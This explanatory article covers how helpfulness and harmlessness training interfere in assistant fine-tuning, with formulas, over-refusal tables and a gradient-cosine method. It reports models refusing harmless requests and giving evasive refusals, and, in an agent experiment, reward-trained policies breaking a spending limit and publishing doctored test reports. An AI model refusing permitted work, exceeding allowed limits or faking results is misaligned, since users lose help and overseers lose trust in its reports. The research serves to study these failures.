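# Interference between helpfulness and harmlessness in assistant fine-tuning, and on-policy sampling of rare safety cases

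## How an assistant is trained towards two goals at once

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude begins as a language model that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in ordinary text. Developers then train it further, in a stage called fine-tuning or post-training, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing the text. They want it to be helpful and to avoid harm. Training for either goal adjusts the same weights, the billions of numbers that determine the model's output, so training for one can change how well the model does on the other.

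On many requests, helpfulness and harmlessness favor the same answer. One example is the question "How can I improve my sleep quality?", from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A good answer recommends a fixed wake time and no caffeine after lunch, and suggests seeing a clinician if the trouble persists. Raters would pick this answer whether they were looking for usefulness or for danger.

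*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) shows two responses to a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. One recommends a fictional app for doing it. The other declines because hacking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. If the app were real, the first response would be more useful to the person asking but worse for the neighbour, and no rewording could make a single response best for both.

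### What trainers mean by the two words

The helpfulness objective is the training signal that rewards doing what the user legitimately wants, and doing it well. The harmlessness objective rewards avoiding responses that would cause or assist harm. The two conflict in the wifi example when the user's intent is uncertain, because the model has only the text, and someone locked out of their own router may type nearly the same sentence as an intruder. If the user were known to be an intruder, a strict reading of "legitimately" would remove the conflict, since nobody has a legitimate claim to the neighbour's network.

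In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an Anthropic study, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. For helpfulness, workers asked a model for help with any text-based task and chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, they did red-teaming, which means they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as toxic language or help with planning a bank robbery, and they chose the more harmful of two responses. *Constitutional AI*, published by Anthropic later that year, counted both injury to the user and assistance with the user's harmful aims as harmful.

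An assistant can be harmless without being useful. As Bai and colleagues point out in *Constitutional AI*, an assistant that answered every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but worthless. In practice, this failure usually takes the form of over-refusal, where the assistant refuses harmless requests or answers them evasively.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to predict those responses token by token, using the same loss as in pretraining on web text. They leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model learns to answer users rather than imitate them. For a harmful request, the good response might be a polite refusal that gives a reason. The model is only trained on responses to imitate, so it gets no direct signal about which responses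 to avoid.

Preference comparisons fill that gap. A person, or now often another model, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. In their 2022 Anthropic study, Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons over three rounds. The last round, which used the newest models, included no red-teaming data. The labels were noisy, and Anthropic's own researchers agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

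Developers then fit a reward model to the comparisons. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, the score of a response. The standard fit uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response over another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, the loss is

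$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. With equal scores the loss is about 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 3 points it falls to about 0.05, so minimising the loss pushes the scores apart in the direction the raters chose.

Only differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, and no point on the scale means "acceptable". If both responses are terrible, the less terrible one still wins. This matters below because red-teaming produces many such pairs.

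The two goals can be combined in the reward model. Bai and colleagues trained a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the later stages used one score per response. How much each goal counted then depended on the mix of comparisons used to train the reward model and the mix of prompts used in the next stage.

### Learning from the policy's own responses

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The policy is the model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A rollout is one complete response, or sequence of actions, sampled from the policy during training. The algorithm samples rollouts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring rollouts more likely.

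Each change is a gradient step. Write $\theta$ for the weights and $J(\theta)$ for the average reward the policy earns with them. The gradient $\nabla J$ is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises $J$ fastest, and the optimiser moves a short distance that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

When a training batch mixes ordinary requests with dangerous ones, the optimiser adds the gradients from both and takes one step along the sum. The learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of that step.

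Nobody can compute $\nabla J$ exactly, since that would mean scoring every possible response. The policy gradient estimates it from samples:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the policy gives to response $y$, and $R$ is the reward. Training samples a response, finds the direction in weight space that would make it more likely, and moves the weights that way in proportion to the reward. The average is over responses the policy itself produces, so a response with a probability of one in ten thousand will appear about once in ten thousand rollouts, and its reward cannot affect the update until it does.

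Updates based on raw rewards are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, an estimate of how well the policy normally does on the prompt. The difference is called the advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The 2022 Anthropic study used proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally trains a second large network to estimate the baseline and limits how much each batch can change the policy. The study also subtracted a small penalty from the reward for drifting away from the starting model, though Bai and colleagues thought this penalty may have been unnecessary.

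Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples $n$ responses to the same prompt, scores them all, and uses the group as its own yardstick:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Suppose the policy gives eight responses and a checker awards 1 to a success and 0 to a failure. If one succeeds, the mean is 0.125, so the success is 0.875 above the mean and each failure is 0.125 below it. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation, about 0.33, gives roughly +2.65 and −0.38. Some versions skip the division. According to Lambert, the trade-off is that dividing gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all responses get the same result, while skipping it means learning less from a prompt on which a single response succeeded.

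If all eight responses fail, each reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no learning signal. This happens often in mathematics. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, found a correct solution to fewer than half the problems in a commonly used training set, even with 32 attempts at each. The paper uses the version without the division, but the advantages are zero either way.

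When safety training uses a reward model, the scores vary continuously, so exact ties are unusual and the update seldom vanishes. But the reward model can only rank responses the policy has produced. If a group consists of eight flat refusals, training favors the best of them and can't reinforce a thoughtful answer that would have scored higher, because the policy never sampled one.

### Stored pairs, and whose samples they are

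Developers can also skip the reward model and the sampling. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy straight from stored comparisons. It computes the score of a response from the policy itself:

$$s(y) = \beta \big(\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The score is how far the policy has raised the response's log-probability above the value that a frozen reference copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, gives it, multiplied by a constant $\beta$ that governs how tightly training holds the policy to the reference. The loss is then the Bradley-Terry loss again, with this score in place of the reward model's:

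$$L = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_c) - s(y_r)\big)$$ The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, and Lambert notes an awkward consequence: training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one more. The lost probability has to go somewhere, possibly to responses that appear in no pair and that no rater has looked at.

On-policy training uses samples from the current policy, such as the groups of responses in GRPO. Off-policy training uses samples from another source, such as human demonstrations or another model. For example, the preference data for Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, pairs chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B with rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B, a much weaker model from the same family.

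The term "on-policy" is used loosely. Lambert observes that people who work on preference training also apply it to responses from the checkpoint they started with, even after training has moved the policy away from it. Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 model, used preference pairs in which some responses came from the model under training and others from a wider pool. Even reinforcement learning is often slightly off-policy, because it is common to take up to four gradient steps on one batch before sampling again. For rare cases, the important difference is that off-policy data can contain anything a person or another model can write, while on-policy data is limited to what the policy already does.

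Current recipes repeat and reorder all these stages. Some developers now train separate specialist models, each with its own supervised and reinforcement learning stages, and then train a single model to match the specialists on samples that the single model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The different objectives are still combined in one set of weights, but later in training.

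### Conflicting goals, conflicting data, interfering updates

An assistant may start to refuse ordinary questions after a developer adds harmlessness training. This can have three quite different causes, which people tend to group together as "the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness".

Helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict on the request itself. No reply to the wifi intruder is both the most helpful and the most harmless, so somebody has to decide which goal takes priority. More data or a better optimiser will not remove the need for that decision.

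The data may also make the goals look opposed when a response exists that would serve both. At an earlier stage of the 2022 Anthropic study, many of the policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced the problem partly to how they had collected the harmlessness comparisons. Red-teamers picked the more harmful response at each turn and the conversation continued from there, so the dialogues grew steadily more harmful. After the opening turn, the data held almost no examples of a good reply to a harmful request. Replying "I can't answer that" was enough for a high score and was much easier to learn than being helpful. The researchers would have preferred an assistant that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". Such a reply serves both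 goals tolerably well, but their comparisons gave the policy almost no way to discover it. The study still found that training on helpfulness and harmlessness data together could serve both goals. *Constitutional AI* reports a related fault in the same data, which is that the crowdworkers had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs.

The remaining cause of interference is the gradient updates. Flawless data could contain two prompts, one asking how to kill a frozen computer process and the other how to kill a neighbour's dog. The right behaviour is obvious for each, and a model of any size can represent both. But if, early in training, the weights respond to both prompts largely through the word "kill", a gradient step that makes refusal more likely for the dog prompt also makes it more likely for the computer prompt. The gradients of the two objectives then point partly against each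 other, which researchers measure with the gradient cosine, and a small step along one alone makes the other objective worse. Weights that satisfy both objectives exist, but training may not reach them, or may reach them slowly.

You can't tell from a rising refusal rate which of these causes is responsible, and the fixes have little in common. Conflicting goals require a policy decision, conflicting data require new comparisons, and interfering updates require a change in how the optimiser combines gradients or in what it samples. A fix can also partly work without revealing the cause. Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, which would probably help a little whatever the cause.

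On-policy sampling adds a difficulty that would exist even if the two goals never conflicted. A rare safety case is a safety-relevant situation seldom met in training, either because the prompt is rare or because the policy seldom samples the response that matters. The hostage negotiator's reply is rare for the second reason. The prompts were plentiful, but a policy that has learned to reply "I can't answer that" will hardly ever produce a better response to reinforce.

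This raises the questions of whether training for one goal damages the other when both share the same weights, and whether a policy that learns from its own rollouts gets enough samples of rare safety cases to learn them.

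## Whether training for one goal damages the other

Anthropic's 2022 study collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, so the researchers could train on either kind alone. The two kinds were roughly balanced only in the first round, which used the project's earliest model and produced 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 from red-teaming. In the second round, a reward model picked the best of several candidate responses (usually 16) before workers saw them. That round added 52,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 from red-teaming. The last round added 22,000 helpfulness comparisons and none from red-teaming. The final reward model therefore learned about harm almost entirely from conversations with the earliest model.

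Bai and colleagues asked red-teamers to choose the more harmful response for two reasons. They wanted workers to find out how far they could push a model, and in early trials some workers got confused and made labelling errors when they had to provoke bad behaviour but choose the least harmful response. Bai and colleagues later blamed some of the over-refusal on asking for the more harmful response.

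### What happened when Anthropic varied the mixture

To see how far the two sets of labels disagreed, the team trained reward models on mixtures running from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, always with 42,000 comparisons in total. Reward models trained on only one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. Random guessing would get half the pairs right, so a score far below half means the reward model had learned a real pattern that was opposite to the labels. This makes sense for red-teaming pairs, since a response that helps with a bank robbery looks more helpful than one that refuses.

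A reward model trained only on helpfulness was trained without harmlessness labels, so its results don't show that training for one goal damages the other. Reward models trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data are better evidence, and they learned both goals. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, stayed closer to their best accuracy as the mixture changed than the small ones did. In a related test, Bai and colleagues raised the weight on the harmlessness loss from 1 to 10. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters and by 1.5% in the one with 52 billion. They suspect that a reward model in effect classifies the request and then scores the response by the matching standard, and that larger models separate the two kinds of request better.

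The team also added comparisons of article summaries to the training data, which provides a useful control. Large reward models trained on this mix did as well on each kind of data as models trained on that kind alone. Summarisation uses the same weights as harmlessness, so sharing weights did no visible damage by itself. The researchers describe the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as relatively unique among the combinations they tried.

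The over-refusal showed up in the policies. During reinforcement learning, the researchers tracked reward separately on red-teaming and helpfulness prompts. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were well within that range. The researchers concluded that they had over-optimised the policy for harmlessness and under-optimised it for helpfulness. Since a flat refusal was enough for a high harmlessness score, further training on red-teaming prompts probably did little except make the policy refuse more.

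By the end of the project, policies trained on both kinds of data were very helpful and much less harmful than policies trained on helpfulness alone, which red-teamers found far easier to exploit. On general benchmarks, training on human feedback lowered the scores of small models, but the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models got better at answering questions without worked examples in the prompt. Bai and colleagues warn that alignment work only on small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. They also note that 52-billion-parameter models generated almost all of the responses that workers compared, so the data may have suited large policies better.

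### Harmlessness without evasion

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced the harmlessness labels with model-generated ones. A helpful-only model answered red-teaming prompts, criticised its answers according to 16 written principles, and rewrote them. The team fine-tuned a fresh model on the rewrites and ordinary helpful answers. A model then compared pairs of responses using similar principles. The team trained the reward model for reinforcement learning on these 182,831 machine-labelled comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

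The resulting policies were almost never evasive, and they were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels for both goals. The team plotted harmlessness against helpfulness over the course of training. Each method traced a rough Pareto front, the set of outcomes at which neither goal can improve without worsening the other, and the new method's front was further out.

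Some of the measured trade-off depends on what the experimenter tells the raters. For their evaluation, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. In the earlier study, the instruction was only to choose the less harmful one. Under the new instruction, the harmlessness gap between the helpful-only policy and the policy trained on both goals became much smaller. The second policy's harmlessness score even fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect this was because it was growing more evasive. Under the old instruction, the same change might have counted as an improvement.

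*Constitutional AI* doesn't show how much of the improvement came from better labels, because the team changed both the supervised stage and the source of the labels. Some tension between the goals also remained, since reward models trained on human labels scored answers higher for harmlessness but lower for helpfulness as the model repeatedly rewrote them. The drop in helpfulness is hard to interpret because these were answers to red-teaming prompts, where a low score can just mean that the policy refused a harmful request. Too much training also caused new problems, as policies became harsh with users or added "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their replies to most red-teaming prompts.

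OpenAI later made a similar change to the training target. Ordinary refusal training teaches the policy to comply or refuse depending on whether the user's intent is acceptable. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward based on the output instead. It penalises unsafe content in proportion to its severity and rewards both direct answers and indirect help, such as pointing to a safe alternative. The policy can then give part of an answer and leave out the details that would make it actionable.

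This matters most for dual-use requests, where the same information can serve legitimate or harmful purposes. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was safer on such prompts than o3, had less severe remaining failures, and was substantially more helpful. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, so that comparison alone would be weak evidence, but the paper reports the same pattern in controlled experiments. Gains in both safety and helpfulness suggest that refusal training had been well short of the Pareto front. A trade-off remains, however, because a toxicologist who gets the general mechanism without the doses still gets less than she asked for.

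*ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model to explain its refusals and offer alternatives, without changing which requests it refuses. This should make refusals more pleasant to receive, but it would presumably do little for users whose harmless questions are refused.

### Over-refusal and unsafe answers side by side

A developer who reports only unsafe responses, or only refusals of harmless requests, can make a model look better than it is. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured both on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, which is trained to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. They tested four published safety-trained models and two versions of their own method, which uses GRPO with separate rewards for behaviors such as spotting malicious intent and offering useful advice. The safety score below is the average percentage of safe responses on two sets of harmful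 prompts, as judged by an automatic classifier. The other column gives the percentage of harmless requests that the model refused, averaged over three test sets.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 4.7% | 51.7 |
| SafeChain | 2.0% | 59.3 |
| R1-Act | 49.3% | 78.8 |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 64.7% | 97.1 |
| SAVeR², no harmless lookalikes in training | 47.7% | 99.0 |
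| SAVeR², with harmless lookalikes | 22.3% | 96.1 |

Safety training made the model refuse ten times as many harmless requests. The team then added harmless training prompts that resemble harmful ones, and rewarded the model for recognising that they were harmless and giving a useful answer. False refusals fell by more than half, while the safety score fell by about 3 points. This looks like a trade-off, though a much better one than the first version of the method offered. False refusals are also far from eliminated, since the model still refused 39% of the test prompts from FalseReject, the collection that supplied the added training prompts.

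STAR-1 beats R1-Act in both columns, so R1-Act is not on the Pareto front. SAVeR² with lookalikes is about as safe as RealSafe-R1 and refuses roughly a third as many harmless requests. Developers whose model is off the front can improve helpfulness and harmlessness together. If their model became both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests, they can't infer anything from that about the unavoidable trade-off.

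### The safety tax on reasoning models

A model can also become less helpful by getting worse at its tasks, a loss researchers call the safety tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a loss of general performance that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably" cause, and reports that known remedies still leave a slight loss. "Inevitably" is a strong word for a definition, and the size of the tax varies enormously.

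*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) started with s1.1-32B, a reasoning model built on an ordinary assistant from the Qwen family. Reasoning training had raised average accuracy on three mathematics and science benchmarks from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it had also raised the share of harmful questions that got a harmful answer from 16.7% to 60.4%. Here, training for a kind of helpfulness had damaged harmlessness. The team then fine-tuned the model for five passes over 1,000 safety examples, trying two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs each harmful question with a short, fixed piece of "thinking" and a flat refusal. The other dataset, drawn from SafeChain, has long chains of thought.

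DirectRefusal cut harmful answers to 0.8%, but accuracy fell to 32.5%, below its level before the reasoning training. SafeChain left accuracy at 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training in this way.

The trade-off was less clear in two other models that Huang and colleagues trained on SafeChain. LIMO-32B, a reasoning model, lost accuracy without becoming safer. Its accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4%, and its rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. A sibling model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 lost only 1 point of accuracy on the same questions, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. SafeChain's text came from a DeepSeek model, and Huang and colleagues guessed that safety data does less damage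 when it resembles what the model would have written anyway.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested that guess in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They first had s1.1-7B, the model about to receive safety training, rewrite the safety examples in its own words. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. Then they fine-tuned as usual. Before any safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and 38.3% on safety.

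| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting removed about three quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal and a fifth with STAR-1. The rewritten examples still taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so in the worst cases much of the loss came from how the examples were worded rather than what they taught. But rewriting probably changed length as well as style, because DirectRefusal's fixed thinking text is very short and a reasoning model asked to put it "in your own words" may well write more. Five passes over examples with hardly any thinking could teach a model to stop thinking on mathematics problems too. DirectRefusal's safety score also fell by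 3 points after rewriting, mostly on prompts written to trick the model.

The design of these experiments makes a large loss of capability likely. The model is trained on safety examples without any reasoning problems, so nothing in the training corrects it when its mathematics gets worse. Sun and colleagues mixed reasoning problems into safety training, and their 7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics, coding and general knowledge fell from 65.5 to 64.8. When they left the reasoning problems out, its score on one mathematics benchmark fell from 93.1 to 90.6 and its score on a coding benchmark from 33.7 to 30.1, with no consistent gain in safety. Their method also adjusts how the optimiser combines the two kinds of update, so the small loss can't be credited to the mixed data alone.

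The safety tax from the same dataset can also vary widely. Training on STAR-1 lowered benchmark scores by 17 points in the experiments by Xie and colleagues and by about 4 points in those by Sun and colleagues, who used a different reasoning model of the same size and other benchmarks. A figure for the safety tax therefore means little without details of the model, training and benchmarks behind it.

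### An agent with a spending limit

Most of these results depend on a crowdworker's or a classifier's judgement of which answers are harmful. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, built tasks in which a program can check both whether the work was done and whether the rule was followed. The policy is Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model acting as an agent that calls tools over many steps. In one family of tasks, it has a list of computing jobs, some local capacity and access to an external service. The instructions limit how many requests it may send to the service, but it can exceed this limit and finish more jobs by doing so. Useful work is measured as the business value of the jobs it actually completed, with 1 as the full amount.

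Shen kept only tasks that met two conditions. The agent must be able to reach the minimum goal without breaking the rule, and the best reward available by breaking it, $V_s^*$, must exceed the best reward available within it, $V_c^*$. A policy trained on reward alone then has an incentive to overspend, even though the reward measures the work accurately. Shen trained one policy on that reward (task-only training) and another on the same reward minus a penalty $\lambda$ whenever the record of its actions contained a violation (safety training). The penalty makes the best compliant run the better choice exactly when

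$$\lambda > V_s^* - V_c^*$$

and Shen set it to 1. Both policies learned by GRPO from their own rollouts, and Shen gave them no demonstrations of how to comply.

Shen made two versions of each of 24 tasks, differing only in how many requests the agent was allowed to send. Each policy tried each version twice, giving 48 attempts per policy with the lower limit and 48 with the higher limit.

| | Before training | Task-only | Safety-trained |
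|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limit: finished without a violation | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Tight limit: earned more than any compliant run could, by violating | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Tight limit: useful work | 0.675 | 0.908 | 0.689 |
| Generous limit: useful work | 0.834 | 0.999 | 0.965 |
| Generous limit: completed all the work | 62.5% | 97.9% | 89.6% |

Every policy reached the minimum goal in all 48 attempts under the tight limit, so the policies differ in the first row only because of violations. Task-only training did clear damage, reducing clean finishes from 35 to 12. The 0.908 in the third row isn't a fair target for the safety-trained policy, because the task-only policy got part of it by sending requests without permission.

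The version with the generous limit gives a fairer comparison because the extra requests are legitimate there. Safety training raised useful work from 0.834 to 0.965, while task-only training raised it to 0.999, so the penalty reduced the gain by about 3 points. The safety-trained policy also adjusted to the limit instead of sending fewer requests everywhere. In 45 of the 48 attempts with the generous limit, it stayed within that limit but sent more requests than the tight limit would have allowed. On one task, it sent 9 requests under the tight limit and 17 under the generous one.

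It is impossible to say whether those 3 points reflect any interference. Shen trained only one policy of each kind for this comparison, and the gap in the last row is 47 attempts against 43, which another training run could easily change.

When the agent could fake its score, the penalty protected useful work. In a software-repair task, the agent could raise its reward by publishing an outdated or doctored test report. Even in the version with looser rules, task-only training reduced actual repair work from 0.926 to 0.208. Training with the penalty reduced it only to 0.813.

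Making conflict tasks a smaller share of task-only training delayed the damage but didn't prevent it. After an equal amount of training, a policy trained on conflict tasks a quarter of the time made reward-increasing violations in 18.8% of tight-limit attempts, compared with 81.3% for one trained only on conflict tasks. With more training, the quarter mixture reached 97.9%. Adding the penalty late helped less than having it from the start. When Shen took a policy that had already learned to overspend and continued training it with the penalty, it still broke the rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 for a policy that continued without the penalty. The policy trained with the penalty from the start broke the rule in 4 of 48 attempts, on a different selection of tasks.

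The benefit also carried over to new kinds of work. On 32 tasks in which the rules for evidence and approval change partway through, the safety-trained policy finished without a violation 89.1% of the time, compared with 53.1% for the task-only policy. Both policies completed all the work. On a harder set that also changed the agent's permissions, the figures were 56.3% and 45.3%.

This is the clearest evidence that one policy can get better at both goals, but it concerns a narrow kind of harmlessness. The agent has to respect a stated limit but never has to decide whether a stranger's question is dangerous, so the experiment doesn't measure over-refusal in the usual sense. Shen also chose tasks that can always be finished within the limit, which leaves out requests where the agent can't satisfy both goals. The main experiments used a small model. Shen expects stronger models may start out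 safer, but has not tested whether the damage from task-only training grows or shrinks with model size.

### Ambiguous requests or crude labels

Some of the trade-off has to be real. As with the wifi request, the policy can't always help an honest user without also helping an ill-meaning one who types the same sentence. Suppose a fraction $p$ of the people who type it mean harm, a full answer is worth $b$ to each honest person, and it does damage $h$ in the hands of each of the others. Answering beats refusing when

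$$(1-p)\,b > p\,h, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+h}$$

If the damage from a harmful use is 19 times the benefit of a legitimate one, the model should refuse when more than one in 20 people asking mean harm. Some people lose out whether it answers or refuses, because answering enables some harm and refusing denies help to people who mean well. Better use of context will make these cases rarer, and a partial answer can reduce both losses, but neither eliminates them.

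Conflict between the two goals on ambiguous prompts can't explain most of the losses the experiments measured. A mathematics problem is not ambiguous about harm, so when a model loses 39 points of reasoning accuracy after learning to refuse, the cause must be something about the training. Over-refusal benchmarks likewise consist of prompts that their makers consider harmless. Most of the large losses fell sharply when researchers changed the wording of the targets or the mixture of data without changing the goals. Crude labels and targets written as refusals therefore seem to produce most of the trade-off observed on these benchmarks. But the benchmarks consist mainly of clearly harmless and clearly harmful prompts, so they can't show that the trade-off is small on ambiguous ones.

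When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to the training data, the model became about 3 points less safe on prompts that are harmful by design. Neither explanation fits this result very well, because those prompts shouldn't be hard to judge and the new data was meant to make the labels less crude. The extra examples may have made the model more lenient in general, or learning to answer the lookalikes may have interfered with learning to refuse harmful prompts. Noise could also explain part of the drop.

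A cleaner experiment would train three policies from the same checkpoint, using one pool of prompts and one set of labels. One policy would train on the helpfulness data, another on the harmlessness data, and a third on both, with as much of each kind as the single-goal policies received. If the joint policy matched each single-goal policy on that policy's own goal, joint training would be doing no damage, and any remaining over-refusal would have to come from the data. If it did worse even on clear-cut prompts, combining the goals would itself be doing damage. The researchers could then relabel the same prompts, giving graded credit for partial and redirected answers where the old labels rewarded flat refusal, and train all three policies again. Any over-refusal that disappeared would have come from the old labels, while a loss that remained only on ambiguous prompts would reflect a real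 trade-off between the two goals.

Each existing study covers part of this question. Anthropic tested data mixtures that included each goal alone, but it tested them on reward models, not policies. It also kept the total at 42,000 comparisons, so adding data for one goal meant removing data for the other. Shen compared training on the task alone with training on the task and the rule together, but didn't train a policy on the rule alone. Sun and colleagues removed the reasoning problems from their mixture, but didn't train a policy on reasoning problems without the safety data.

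## Measuring interference between gradients

The experiments so far compare models before and after training. When safety training makes a model worse at mathematics, such a comparison can't show whether the cause was conflicting updates, badly worded data, or too many passes over the data. Researchers can look for conflict more directly by computing the gradient of each objective at the same weights and measuring how closely their directions align. This takes little compute, since it needs a few batches of data and no training run.

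### What a small step does to each objective

Write $J_h$ for the helpfulness objective and $J_s$ for the harmlessness objective (s for safety), both scored so that higher is better, and $g_h$ and $g_s$ for their gradients. Suppose training moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \alpha d$, where $d$ is some direction and $\alpha$ is the step size. Over a short distance, each objective changes almost in a straight line, so objective $k$ changes by

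$$J_k(\theta + \alpha d) - J_k(\theta) \approx \alpha\, g_k \cdot d$$

The dot denotes the inner product, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. Each entry of $g_k$ is the objective's rate of change with respect to one weight, and the matching entry of $d$ is how far that weight moves, so their product is that weight's contribution to the approximate change in the objective. Halving the step cuts the approximation error to about a quarter.

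If training follows the helpfulness gradient alone, then $d = g_h$ and harmlessness changes by $\alpha\, g_s \cdot g_h$. Gradient interference occurs when this inner product is negative. Because the inner product is symmetric, a step along the harmlessness gradient alone would in that case reduce helpfulness too.

Inner products grow with the lengths of the gradients, which vary a great deal between models and losses. Researchers therefore usually report the gradient cosine, which divides the lengths out:

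$$\cos\varphi = \frac{g_h \cdot g_s}{\|g_h\|\,\|g_s\|}$$

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Minimising losses instead of maximising rewards flips the sign of both gradients, which leaves the cosine unchanged.

For example, in a model with only two weights, a helpfulness gradient of (3, 1) and a harmlessness gradient of (−1, 1) have an inner product of 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2. Their lengths are about 3.16 and 1.41, so the cosine is about −0.45. The table gives the change in each objective, in units of $\alpha$, for four possible steps.

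| Step | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient alone: (3, 1) | +10 | −2 |
| Harmlessness gradient alone: (−1, 1) | −2 | +2 |
| Both, equal weights: (2, 2) | +8 | 0 |
| Both, harmlessness counted twice: (1, 3) | +6 | +2 |

The cosine is the same in every row, but only the steps along a single gradient make an objective worse. With equal weights, harmlessness doesn't change, and doubling its weight improves both objectives. A negative cosine by itself therefore doesn't mean that training on both objectives harms either one.

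With equal weights, the change in harmlessness is

$$\alpha\, g_s \cdot (g_h + g_s) = \alpha\,\|g_s\|\,\big(\|g_s\| + \cos\varphi\,\|g_h\|\big)$$

so harmlessness falls only if $\|g_s\| + \cos\varphi\,\|g_h\|$ is below zero. In the example this comes to 1.41 − 0.45 × 3.16, which is zero, so the example sits exactly on the boundary. A longer helpfulness gradient at the same angle would push harmlessness down. The two objectives can't both fall, because their changes add up to $\alpha$ times the squared length of the combined step. When one does fall, it is the one with the shorter gradient.

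It therefore matters whether a developer trains on both goals together or one after the other. In the safety-tax experiments, every step followed the safety gradient alone, so any negative cosine with the reasoning gradient would have reduced reasoning ability somewhat. Anthropic's 2022 study used both helpfulness and harmlessness prompts in reinforcement learning, so the effect also depended on the lengths of the gradients and the mix of prompts.

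### Taking the measurement on a language model

For a real assistant the arithmetic is the same with billions of entries, but the experimenter has several choices to make.

1. Choose two data sets. Requests for poems and requests for bomb recipes will probably have nearly unrelated gradients. Harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how to kill a frozen process, are a harder test.
2. Choose a loss for each. It might be the supervised loss on good responses, a preference loss or a policy gradient. Some losses are useless at some points in training. For example, a loss that penalises any departure from a frozen copy of the starting model has a gradient of exactly zero at the first step, when the two are identical.
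3. Choose the weights. These should be the weights that training will change, whether that means the whole model or a small adapter (a set of extra weights that developers often train instead, to save memory).
4. Choose a checkpoint. A model fresh from pretraining and one that has already learned to refuse may give quite different answers.
5. Average the gradient over a batch from each data set, and record the inner product and both lengths. Do this for many batches to see how much the result varies.
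6. Repeat at intervals during training, since both gradients change as the weights move.

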